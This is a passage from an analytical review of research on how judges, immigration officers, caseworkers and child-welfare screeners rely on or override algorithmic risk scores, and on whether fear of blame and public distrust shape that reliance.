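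Election pressure is also temporary. The spiral can continue only if officials are still relying more on the system when new disputes arise, but these judges went back to normal soon after the vote. A long public inquiry might keep up the pressure for years, although it would also give the agency time to repair or withdraw the system.

Public pressure would probably push in a different direction in benefits work, where the mistakes voters hear about are wrongful suspensions. The court results therefore support the incentive model's general prediction about visible mistakes better than they support a universal tendency to rely on algorithms under pressure.

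### Kentucky adds recommendations to existing scores

The reputational explanation for the election result also depends on recommendations doing more than informing judges about risk. Albright tests this directly with about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

Kentucky judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before setting bail. A court officer asked 12 questions and added up the points, with 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 for earlier misdemeanour convictions. The officer could then tell the judge, usually over the phone, whether the total meant low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14–24). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring method stayed the same.

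This was a large change in what the state wanted from its judges. About 90% of defendants had a low or moderate score, but only 32% had been getting what Albright calls lenient bail, meaning bail without a money requirement. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the law as an attempt to reduce the state's jail costs.

Albright first compared how bail decisions changed after the law in low-risk and moderate-risk cases with how they changed in high-risk cases. The rate of lenient bail in the first group was 15 percentage points higher than it would have been if it had changed by the same amount as in high-risk cases. That difference is about half of the first group's earlier rate of 31%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, though Albright had less than three months of data from that period.

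The other comparison covered only defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 risk points and someone with 14 are similar, but after June 2011 only the first got a lenient recommendation. Defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Some of this gap had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for defendants just below the cut-off and "high" for those just above it, and those above it were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants with 14 risk points got lenient bail.

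### Separating the recommendation from the score

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore. Some of the increase in lenient bail might therefore have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time.

Albright estimated how often judges were using risk levels before the law by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. Both groups got no recommendation before the law and the same one after it, so a gap between them should reflect only the risk label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which implies that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9 ≈ 0.8).

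Let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Because judges newly used the labels in about 20% of cases, the effect of the recommendation near the cut-off is

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*

The 6.5-point gap before the law limits how large *L* can be. If the label accounted for all of it, and judges used the label in 80% of cases, *L* would be about 8.1. In that case, the recommendation would have raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, which gives the adjusted estimate of 30–40%.

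| Cases | Baseline rate of lenient bail | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-risk and moderate-risk cases | 31% | 15 points | About 50% |
| Near the cut-off | 16% | 6.2 points | About 40% |
| Near the cut-off, adjusted for new use of risk levels | 16% | 4.6–6.2 points | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanour cases with a score of 0 | 66% | About 15 points | 22% |

The last row provides a second check, covering defendants who faced minor charges and had none of the risk factors. A judge would have learned almost nothing from hearing that they were "low risk", but lenient bail still became much more common for them once the law recommended it.

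### Did the judges want protection from blame?

Albright thinks the recommendations changed the judges' incentives by protecting their reputations. McKay quotes Albright as saying that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Some judges may have changed their decisions because they thought courts should respect what the legislature wanted. Others may have followed the recommendation because it was easier, since overriding it required them to give a reason. Giving one took little effort, as it could be as short as "flight risk", but bail calls lasted only a few minutes. The study also can't rule out loss aversion, because it did not vary what outsiders could see.

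If the judges did want protection, the survey experiment on the drunk driver suggests they may have expected more than citizens would have given them.

The recommendations made these judges more lenient, which matters for the spiral of mistrust because reputational cover can encourage an official to take a risk as well as to avoid one. This effect appeared without a scandal or any sign that the public had lost trust in the courts. The Kentucky evidence supports the idea that officials value having a recommendation to back their decisions, but it does not show that distrust makes them value it more.

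Judges also kept most of their caution after the law. Adding 15 points to the earlier 31% gives about 46%, so judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. If they wanted protection from blame, the recommendation often did not give them enough.

### What happened to release in Kentucky

An earlier study by Megan Stevenson (2018) examined how the Kentucky law affected pretrial decisions as a whole. The law had a much smaller effect on who left jail than on bail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

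The two sets of figures are compatible because money bail does not always keep people in jail. Defendants who can pay are released, so dropping the payment may save them money without changing where they wait for trial. An algorithm can therefore have a large effect on bail conditions but a small one on the number of people in jail.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. The spiral of mistrust depends on officials relying heavily on a system, and many American judges evidently do not.

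### Immigration officers lose the option to recommend release

Until 2017, the risk-assessment tool used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could recommend detaining a person, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor. ICE then changed the tool so that it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell by about half after the change, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%.

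Officers could still release people, but they continued to follow recommendations to detain almost as often as before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation. This gave officers a reason to follow the tool even if the public never heard about the case. As with the German managers, the pressure came from inside the organisation.

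Hausman's result looks like the reverse of Kentucky's, but it cannot isolate the effect of the recommendation because, as Albright points out, ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time. Some officers may have released fewer people because the tool gave them different information about risk, not because they had lost a recommendation that could shield them from blame.

The case is still relevant to link 4. If a tool can never recommend release, only a person can correct a mistaken detention, and here the officers rarely did. ICE's own policy produced this reliance on the tool, so explaining it doesn't require a spiral of public distrust.

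### When following the algorithm improves decisions

In some courts, greater reliance on the algorithm would remove more errors than it left in place, although in the spiral of mistrust it is a source of uncorrected errors. In the published version of the study that covered violent crimes, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

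To make this comparison, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigned judges to cases almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Their cases show roughly how all low-scoring defendants would behave if released, including those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers made similar estimates for other scores, extrapolating where no judge released everyone.

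They then asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the actual result with what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest scores had been released. This avoids blaming a judge for being more lenient than the algorithm, because both release the same number of people.

The 2023 version of the study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random, although the true share could be much higher or lower. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people the judges released, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

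This makes it unclear whether more reliance would increase distrust in the feedback model. If most judges in this city followed the algorithm more closely, they could release the same number of people with less misconduct. The public might then have less to complain about, unless people objected to the use of any algorithm or to its remaining mistakes.

But a judge can follow the algorithm by accepting its ranking of defendants by risk or by accepting its cut-off for detention. The study supports using the ranking, but does not show that the cut-off is in the right place. Before the election, the judges followed the algorithm's detention advice more closely, which could send more people to jail without making the judges any better at identifying the riskier defendants.

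A rule that forced every judge to follow the algorithm would also lose the benefit of the best judges' decisions. Those judges overrode it no less often than the others, so a court could not identify them by their override rates. They also did not differ reliably from the others in experience, party or legal training, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

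The more skilled judges seemed to differ from the others in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, and less to race. They were also more likely to order treatment or supervision, while the less skilled judges relied more on money bail.

After a violent crime, the less skilled judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the skilled judges' rate hardly changed. The crime therefore led the less skilled judges to reject more of the algorithm's lenient advice, even though their overrides generally made decisions worse.

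## Field trials and case data from employment and child welfare agencies

Caseworkers in job centres and child protection agencies seldom face voters, but their supervisors may ask why a client is still out of work or why nobody visited a child who was later hurt. Some agencies have let researchers show staff an algorithm's output in some real cases and hide it in others. Causes are easier to identify in these trials than in court records, where a new law or policy often changed several things at once.

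### The Fribourg experiment

In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, the public employment service tested an algorithm that predicted how long each new job seeker would be unemployed. The service wanted caseworkers to spot people at risk of long unemployment early and give them more help. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) found that caseworkers instead gave more attention to people whom the algorithm expected to find work quickly.

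The experiment covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting with each job seeker, the caseworker answered questions about the person's motivation, job search and salary expectations, and estimated how long finding a job would take. The algorithm combined these answers with administrative records. Caseworkers then saw its prediction for a random half of the job seekers. Every caseworker had clients in both halves, so differences between caseworkers can't explain the results.

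The table shows how seeing the prediction changed what happened, in percentage points, calculated from Arni and Körtner's estimates.

| Predicted unemployment | Second meeting within 30 days | Found work within 3 months | Found work within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| 91–180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The effect on early meetings was 7.0 points larger for people with short predictions than for those with medium ones, and the effect on finding work within three months was 7.4 points larger. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in finding work at 12 months is not, so the extra attention may only have helped people find work sooner. The jobs they found were no worse, since later earnings and returns to unemployment were similar in both halves.

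Early meetings are unlikely to account for the whole effect on jobs. About 6 more people in every 100 had an early meeting, and nearly 7 more in every 100 found work within three months, so a small part of the effect would remain unexplained even if every additional meeting had led to a job. Both estimates are imprecise, however, and the true effect on jobs could be smaller. Caseworkers may also have used their meetings differently. In the 37% of cases with a follow-up survey, job seekers whose caseworkers had seen a short prediction reported being willing to accept somewhat lower wages. They did not send more applications, and caseworkers did not change sanctions, training programmes or application targets much.

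Caseworkers changed whom they met in response to the predictions, even though these explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. Many caseworkers had also resisted the project and largely refused to fill in the questionnaire until supervisors made it almost compulsory.

### How a favourable prediction can create blame

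Arni and Körtner explain the result with a model in which the prediction takes away an excuse. The reasoning has four steps:

1. When a client stays unemployed for a long time, the supervisor can't easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was difficult.
2. A prediction gives the supervisor a benchmark for how long the case should have taken.
3. If the prediction was short, a long spell of unemployment looks like the caseworker's fault. If the prediction was long, the same spell looks like bad luck.
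4. The caseworker therefore puts extra effort into clients with short predictions.

In the model, the caseworker expects a client to be unemployed for *b* days without extra help. Effort *e*, between 0 and 1, reduces this to *b*(1 − *e*). The supervisor tolerates anything up to *κp* days, where *p* is the prediction and *κ* sets the amount of leeway. The caseworker chooses *e* to make the following as large as possible:

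−*αb*(1 − *e*) − (*β*/2)*e*² − *γ* (only if *b*(1 − *e*) > *κp*)

The first term is how much the caseworker minds long unemployment, the second is the cost of effort, and *γ* is the cost of being blamed. Without *γ*, the best level of effort is *αb*/*β*. This rises with *b*, so harder cases get more help, as the canton intended. Fear of blame adds a minimum:

effort needed to avoid blame = 1 − *κp*/*b*

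Suppose *κ* is 1 and the caseworker expects a client to need 120 days. If the algorithm predicts 150 days, the caseworker is safe without any extra effort. If it predicts 90 days for the same client, the caseworker needs an effort of 0.25, and if it predicts 60 days, the caseworker needs 0.5.

A second version of the model adds luck, so effort only changes the chance of missing the benchmark. Effort protects the caseworker most when the benchmark is demanding but within reach. If the algorithm predicts 60 days and the caseworker expects 300, the caseworker will probably miss the benchmark however hard they work, so they have little reason to try. The response should therefore be strongest when the algorithm and the caseworker both expect a quick result.

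This is defensive decision-making, but it works differently from Albright's explanation of Kentucky bail, in which a recommendation protects judges from blame. The Fribourg algorithm made predictions but no recommendations, so caseworkers could not defend themselves by saying they had followed it, and its predictions gave supervisors a reason to blame them.

### Was it really blame?

The experiment did not measure blame or fear of blame. Arni and Körtner assume in their model that supervisors see the predictions when they judge a caseworker's results, and they infer the role of blame from the pattern of meetings.

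Some evidence makes the explanation plausible. Supervisors regularly looked at an index of each office's results, and half of the index depended on how many days of benefits the office paid. In an earlier Swiss survey, 23% of caseworkers had written targets linked to the index, and another 57% discussed the results informally with their supervisors.

Arni and Körtner also have evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy clients to improve their results. Caseworkers who wanted easy clients could have picked them using their own estimates, but when they saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected to find work quickly.

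The model's more specific prediction fits the data less well. When the algorithm and the caseworker both predicted a job within 90 days, seeing the algorithm's prediction made an early second meeting about 13 percentage points more likely, the largest effect of any combination. When the algorithm predicted a job within 90 days but the caseworker expected it to take 91–180 days, seeing the prediction made no difference. But when the caseworker expected it to take more than 180 days, early meetings became about 6 points more likely, even though the benchmark should have seemed out of reach. These groups are small, so the irregularity may be due to chance.

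Caseworkers may also have found a good prediction encouraging. A caseworker who already thought a client was employable might take a matching prediction as a reason to hold one more meeting. Arni and Körtner acknowledge that they don't know which clients caseworkers thought would benefit most from help. Hiding the predictions from supervisors in a random half of cases would separate the two explanations. If caseworkers fear blame, they should respond less when only they can see the prediction.

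If the model is right, public distrust could enter it through *γ*. Angry voters would press managers, managers would look harder for someone to blame, and caseworkers would pay more attention to the benchmark even if they thought it was nonsense. This resembles link 3, except that the official responds to the output without following any advice. The effect would disappear if the scandal were about the algorithm itself, because a supervisor would find it hard to blame someone for missing a benchmark that everyone knew was wrong.

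The errors in Fribourg were also unlikely to cause disputes. People who wrongly got a short prediction received more help, and those who wrongly got a long one lost little. People who really were at risk missed out on extra help without knowing it.

### National child protection records

In American child protection, hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect an investigator should follow up. Many agencies give them an algorithmic risk score. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper by Wu, argues that staff under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendations, and that their work shifts from analysing cases to checking its outputs and handling exceptions.

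Wu uses national records from 2010 to 2023. Counties adopted screening algorithms at different times, so Wu can compare the change in adopting counties with the change in others over the same years. The main results are:

- The number of investigations did not rise.
- The substantiation rate, the share of investigations that confirm maltreatment, fell by about 15%.
- The average investigation took 7.36 days longer, an increase of about 14%.
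- The substantiation rate fell only for reports from professionals, which investigators confirm more often than other reports.

Wu interprets this as a loss of analytical capacity. In Wu's view, staff used to recognise a serious report from a professional, but now they defer to the score and send investigators to the wrong families.

These results are compatible with deference but can't show it. To observe deference, a researcher needs to know what score a worker saw and whether the worker followed it. Wu's outcome measures are the number of investigations and what investigators concluded. Suppose a county used to confirm maltreatment in 20 of every 100 investigations and now confirms it in 17. The totals would be the same whether hotline staff followed bad scores and missed three real cases, or chose exactly the same families as before while investigators started to demand stronger evidence.

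The investigators who confirm maltreatment also usually did not screen the call. If staff were simply accepting the algorithm's output, one might expect them to work faster. Wu attributes the longer investigations to extra checking, but investigators could equally have been more careful.

The tools may also select for something other than confirmed maltreatment. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county whose tool did not use the details of the current allegation, so its predictions did not fully match the legal standard for screening. A family with a long history of problems can get a high score after a report that nobody can prove. An agency that investigates more of these families could have a lower substantiation rate while reaching more children at risk.

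In the same county, access to the score made staff more likely to send families to a less intrusive assessment instead of a traditional investigation. In many American agencies, these assessments end without a formal finding. If other counties made the same change when they adopted an algorithm, confirmed cases could fall even if no one made worse decisions.

Other large-scale evidence is less discouraging. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from more than one million investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, it found smaller gaps between racial groups and no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, though agencies may have intervened more often in poor families. The study looked at tools that agencies use after accepting a report, so it does not directly contradict Wu.

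### When the scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a better view of workers' deference to an algorithm. In August 2016, the county introduced a screening tool that showed hotline workers a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that someone would report the child again or the county would remove the child from home. For a while, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did in 11,802 referrals.

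The tool also marked the riskiest cases as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, workers could decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval. The table shows how often they sent cases for investigation.

| What workers saw | Share they sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Any mandatory flag | 66% |
| A mandatory flag shown by mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
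| Other scores of 11–15 | About 30% |

Workers investigated families with wrongly low scores about twice as often as other families with similar scores on the screen. If they had blindly followed the tool, the last two rows would be the same. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions seem justified. Even when the fault had lowered the placement score by more than 12 points, workers were as likely to investigate the highest-risk cases as when the flag appeared.

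The tool still influenced their decisions. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before they had it and 71% afterwards, while the total share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. They used the scores while correcting many of the errors.

Workers were less successful when the tool wrongly flagged a family for investigation, and they still investigated more than half of these families. A 2022 follow-up, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found only 41 such cases. Workers investigated them more often than similar cases without a flag, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the strict significance test the researchers had chosen, but they saw a slight tendency towards automation bias.

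Workers had to ask a supervisor to reject a flag, so rejecting one took more effort than accepting it, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool. If the follow-up is right, workers deferred most where the agency had made it hardest to disagree, which could happen without anyone losing trust in the agency.

The fault was not random, which weakens the comparison. Families with complicated histories may have been more likely both to get a wrong score and to worry an experienced worker. The follow-up adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker, and still found that workers caught cases whose scores were too low. But it could not reproduce the fault or rule out other differences between the families.

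Workers also had information that many officials lack, because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records in the county's database even while the tool was misreading them. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. HMRC's temporary staff had neither that experience nor an early check of payroll records.

### Randomised trials in child protection

The Allegheny study shows that workers can ignore a bad score, but not whether having a score helps children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when workers had access to the algorithm for their cases than those in the control group.

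Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and had a few minutes to decide on each one. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county would place a child in foster care within two years. They did not have to consult it, but did in at least 73% of decisions.

The teams investigated more of the children who later suffered harm and fewer of those in better health, without carrying out more investigations overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through family records, so they paid more attention to information the algorithm didn't have, such as who was living in the home and what had recently changed. The benefits came mainly from complicated cases.

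This is hard to reconcile with routine deference. A team that defers to the score should investigate more families with high scores, but these teams used the score to decide what to discuss. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the main result because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself.

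By contrast, most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. The social workers had details from the caller that the algorithm lacked, and they had to persuade colleagues. A judge decides alone, and impressions of a defendant may be a poor guide to risk.

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) describe a 14-month trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, with little change for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though some of that fall could reflect the placements themselves, since neighbours and teachers may no longer see a child who has left home. Greater reliance on the score does not seem to have produced more harm in this trial.

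A third trial found much smaller effects. Douglas County, Colorado, began testing its tool in a year-long randomised trial in February 2019. Grimon and Mills report that an early version of the evaluation by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic and the way the county assigned cases left too little data to detect effects on children. The evaluation was published in the Journal of Human Resources in 2025. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's impact as unexpectedly modest. Transcripts of the trial's meetings show no straightforward deference to the scores.

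### Errors over time

For link 4, the important question is whether staff leave a system's errors uncorrected. The studies differ in how directly they can answer it.

| Study | Researchers could compare scores with decisions | Researchers knew which outputs were wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arni and Körtner | Yes | Yes, once the person found work or stayed unemployed | Effort went to people with short predictions |
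| Wu | No | No | Fewer confirmed cases |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Yes | Yes, from recalculated scores | Staff caught many low scores but fewer mistaken flags |
| Grimon and Mills | Yes | No | Fewer injuries |

Only the Allegheny study had both known software errors and a record of how staff responded to them, so it deserves the most weight on this question. It contradicts the general claim that officials let errors through. But staff may have caught errors there because many had learned to screen calls without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline made decisions closer to the scores than senior colleagues who had worked there before the tool. This does not prove automation bias, since the newcomers may be following good advice. Still, an agency could lose its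 ability to catch faults as older staff retire, even if nobody is afraid of blame.

None of these studies measured public distrust. Some of the agencies faced criticism, and Allegheny County DHS (2024) acknowledges that its use of the tool has been controversial. But no one tracked residents' opinions and checked whether hotline staff overrode the scores more or less often as those opinions changed. The trials can show how officials respond to an algorithm, which is part of link 3, but not whether a loss of public trust changes that response. Researchers may get more chances to study this, since ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the federal agency for children and families, encourages the use of predictive models.

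Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county where a technical limitation let child welfare screening teams see risk scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports and had no clear effect on higher-risk ones. Since agencies mainly fear the publicity after a missed case of abuse, a low score may have given teams some justification for not investigating, or it may just have reassured them.

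These effects were small and concentrated in the first months. Staff may have lost interest in the score, or learned what raised it and applied the same reasoning in the afternoon, which would hide its influence. Vaithianathan also leads research on developing such tools, although a fading effect does not favor them. The difference between morning and afternoon decisions shrank, whereas it should have grown if habit or fear had been making these teams steadily more dependent on the score.

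## Interviews and transcripts: how officials use and explain scores

Court and agency records can show that an official agreed with a score, but not how the official used it. One judge may detain a defendant because the score is high. Another may decide to detain the defendant based on the police report, then cite the high score to justify a decision they would have made without it.

A judge may also want to release someone but dare to do so only because a low score offers some protection if things go wrong. With this reputational cover, the score changes the decision by giving the judge a way to justify it.

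| How the judge uses the score | Decision without the score | What the court record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it | Possibly different | Agreement |
| Cites it for a decision already made | The same | Agreement |
| Relies on it as cover for a risky choice | Different | Agreement |

If judges cite scores only to justify decisions they have already made, the mistakes are their own, and a better algorithm would not correct them. But a family that hears a judge attribute a detention to a risk score could reasonably blame the algorithm, so a score that did not affect the decision could still cause distrust. To tell whether a score influenced a decision or only justified it afterwards, researchers have to ask officials about their decisions or listen while they make them.

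### Judges short of time or facing criticism

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges who ran pretrial hearings in four large US courts, 44% of all the judges assigned to this work there. Esthappan also interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers (the staff who prepare the scores), and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts, in the Midwest.

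The hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and many judges relied on scores they knew to be flawed. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Williams, pointed out that some of the information came from defendants themselves and that the criminal history might be incomplete, but she still found very high and very low scores useful. Judge Brown said that when he saw a high score, he looked for the reason behind it and considered whether he agreed. But if he had rushed into court without preparing, he went straight to the number. These judges used the scores without much trust in them, and did so from lack of time rather than fear.

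Judges also used scores to deflect criticism. Judge Hall admitted that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" when a victim wants the defendant locked up. Hall can then answer that the law and a favourable score guide his decision. In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief comment about the case.

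These judges seem to have kept their discretion and used the authority of the numbers when it helped them, although Porter's theory of mechanical objectivity implies a loss of discretion.

It can be hard to tell whether a judge has set a score aside for political reasons or for good ones. Judge Garcia told Esthappan that the tool did not account for guns with extended magazines, which hold more ammunition than usual. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man charged with an offence involving an extended magazine, interrupting his lawyer's argument that he had a low score. Garcia may have been protecting herself, but she had also identified something the tool did not measure. She was equally willing to reject high scores, such as one for a 62-year-old with a tiny amount of crack cocaine and a long criminal record.

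### Which mistakes bring blame

The judges described the same asymmetry assumed in the incentive models. Judge Jones's "worst nightmare" was releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurt somebody. Judges in the Southern court described a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that could put them in the next day's paper. They described no similar public criticism of judges who detained people needlessly.

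According to Esthappan, judges take a political risk when they release someone against a score, but not when they are harsher than the score suggests. McLaughlin and Spiess assume almost the same thing in their model. The interviews are evidence that some judges think this way, whether or not voters would actually blame them.

Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to justify punitive decisions. That would help explain why judges more closely follow advice to detain defendants when an election is near. But Judge Hall used scores to resist victims' demands for detention, so protection from blame can also support leniency, as in Kentucky. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure how judges' use of scores affected who went free, so it cannot show whether the punitive or the lenient effect was larger.

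Public controversy may also make a score less useful as protection. Judges appeared more worried about the political legitimacy of scores in the Northwestern and Midwestern courts, where bail reform had become a political issue. This is some evidence against link 3. But Esthappan does not report whether these judges cited scores less often, and the four courts used different tools.

### Pretrial officers who override to avoid blame

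A pretrial officer usually handles a recommendation before a judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process, 48 of them in Virginia and the rest across 11 states, and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, a tool combines a defendant's risk level with the type of charge and recommends release or detention. An officer who disagrees can override the recommendation by giving the court a written reason.

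Some officers did this because they feared blame. One would not recommend releasing people charged with child sex offences because of how it would look, even though they often had no criminal record. Another advised against bond in rape cases in case the defendant attacked somebody else. This officer preferred to "let the judge override me", so that nobody could hold the pretrial agency responsible.

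These officers did not expect that saying they had only followed the tool would protect them from blame, so they relied on it less, the reverse of link 3. They still behaved as the incentive model predicts, because they feared a mistaken release and the tool was recommending release.

Prosecutors had already made staff at one agency feel personally responsible for the tool's recommendations, especially in cases of domestic violence and child sexual abuse. The agency began to put a disclaimer on every report, explaining that the recommendation came from the software and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion. The disclaimer let officers pass on a recommendation without overriding it or appearing to endorse it.

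Officers also overrode the tool for reasons other than fear. One believed that a homeless person who used heroin every day would be safer in jail, and the tool did not account for that danger to the defendant. Other officers hardly ever overrode it. One of them firmly believed that the tool worked best when staff did not change its recommendations.

### Overrides that leave no record

Under state guidelines, Virginia's officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. Officers can get around this by describing a defendant's circumstances to the court without recording a formal override. For example, an officer who disagrees with 50 of 200 recommendations could formally override 30 and write notes discouraging the court from following the other 20. The recorded override rate would be 15%, although the officer opposed 25% of the recommendations.

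Officers can also change the recommendation itself. One told Riley about revisiting the employment and drug use entries when a defendant was close to the cut-off, to see whether a different answer would change the result. The officer sometimes kept the change. Even honest officers can score the same person differently. One counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, while a colleague in the same agency required 30.

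If officers adjust an algorithm's inputs, studies based on court data become harder to interpret. A judge who follows the recommendation will appear to agree with the algorithm but will partly be agreeing with the officer, and an error could come from the officer's entries rather than the tool. A strict limit on overrides may make this problem worse by encouraging staff to express disagreement in ways that researchers and supervisors cannot count.

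### Explaining away a score

Unlike interviews, recordings capture what officials say while they are making a decision. Eiermann and colleagues analysed discussions of 207 reports of suspected child maltreatment from 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. In the county's randomised trial, some of the reports went to teams that could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home within two years.

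Staff had three hours of training on the tool. For each report, they spent an average of about seven and a half minutes going through the family's history and the new allegation. They then discussed whether to investigate, and opened the score only after reaching an initial view. This order makes it easier to see when a score changed someone's mind.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed what staff did. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led staff to alert colleagues who already had an open case on the child. Both changes were towards more intervention, as one would expect if staff worried more about missing abuse than about troubling a family needlessly.

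Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but had little use for those in the middle. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". A team had to either investigate or close the report, and a middling score did not clearly favour either. The screen also showed the probability behind each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. A team could have agreed on a level of risk that justified an investigation, but the transcripts contain no sign that any did.

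When a score matched the team's decision, staff accepted it and moved on. When it did not, they looked for faults in the score, usually without reopening the decision. They gave three main kinds of explanation:

- **Past records:** the tool gave too much weight to a family's history, so families with long records got inflated scores and those with none got low ones.
- **Particular risk factors:** the tool overreacted to things such as a parent's drinking.
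- **Missing context:** the tool did not know, for example, that a family was already working with a social worker.

One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns in the family's record were old and the agency had already investigated them.

Some of these criticisms were correct. The score did not use any details of the new allegation, so it could not reflect a recent injury. Other criticisms were guesses. Staff sometimes expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this tool did not use those records. A team could therefore dismiss a high score for a reason that did not apply.

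This is a form of selective adherence. It limits automation bias, because a wrong score is unlikely to change a decision the team has already made. But, as with the Dutch police officers, staff are unlikely to correct a wrong score if they have made the same mistake themselves.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions. They take this to confirm that the scores seldom changed what teams did, but the transcripts are better evidence. If staff and the tool had both been good at recognising the same risks, scores and decisions would have matched even if nobody had looked at the scores. The estimate is also imprecise, as it is compatible with a 10-point higher score being associated with anywhere from about 60% lower to about 80% higher odds of an investigation.

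Staff knew that researchers were recording them and may have questioned the scores more than usual to seem thoughtful. The recordings were also made in just one county, soon after it introduced the tool.

### What officials say about their own deference

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools in the UK and the US. Nine described combining the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Five described ignoring the tool, and one deferred to it. Two people fit two categories and are counted twice. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool, so they could describe only what they expected to do.

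When talking about her work, the practitioner who deferred told Snow that even five risk flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow asked her to imagine meeting a child with five flags and finding no cause for concern, she said she would investigate immediately. She may only have been cautious about the child's safety. Snow suggests that closing a worrying case because of a low score would be a clearer sign of deference, and nobody described doing that.

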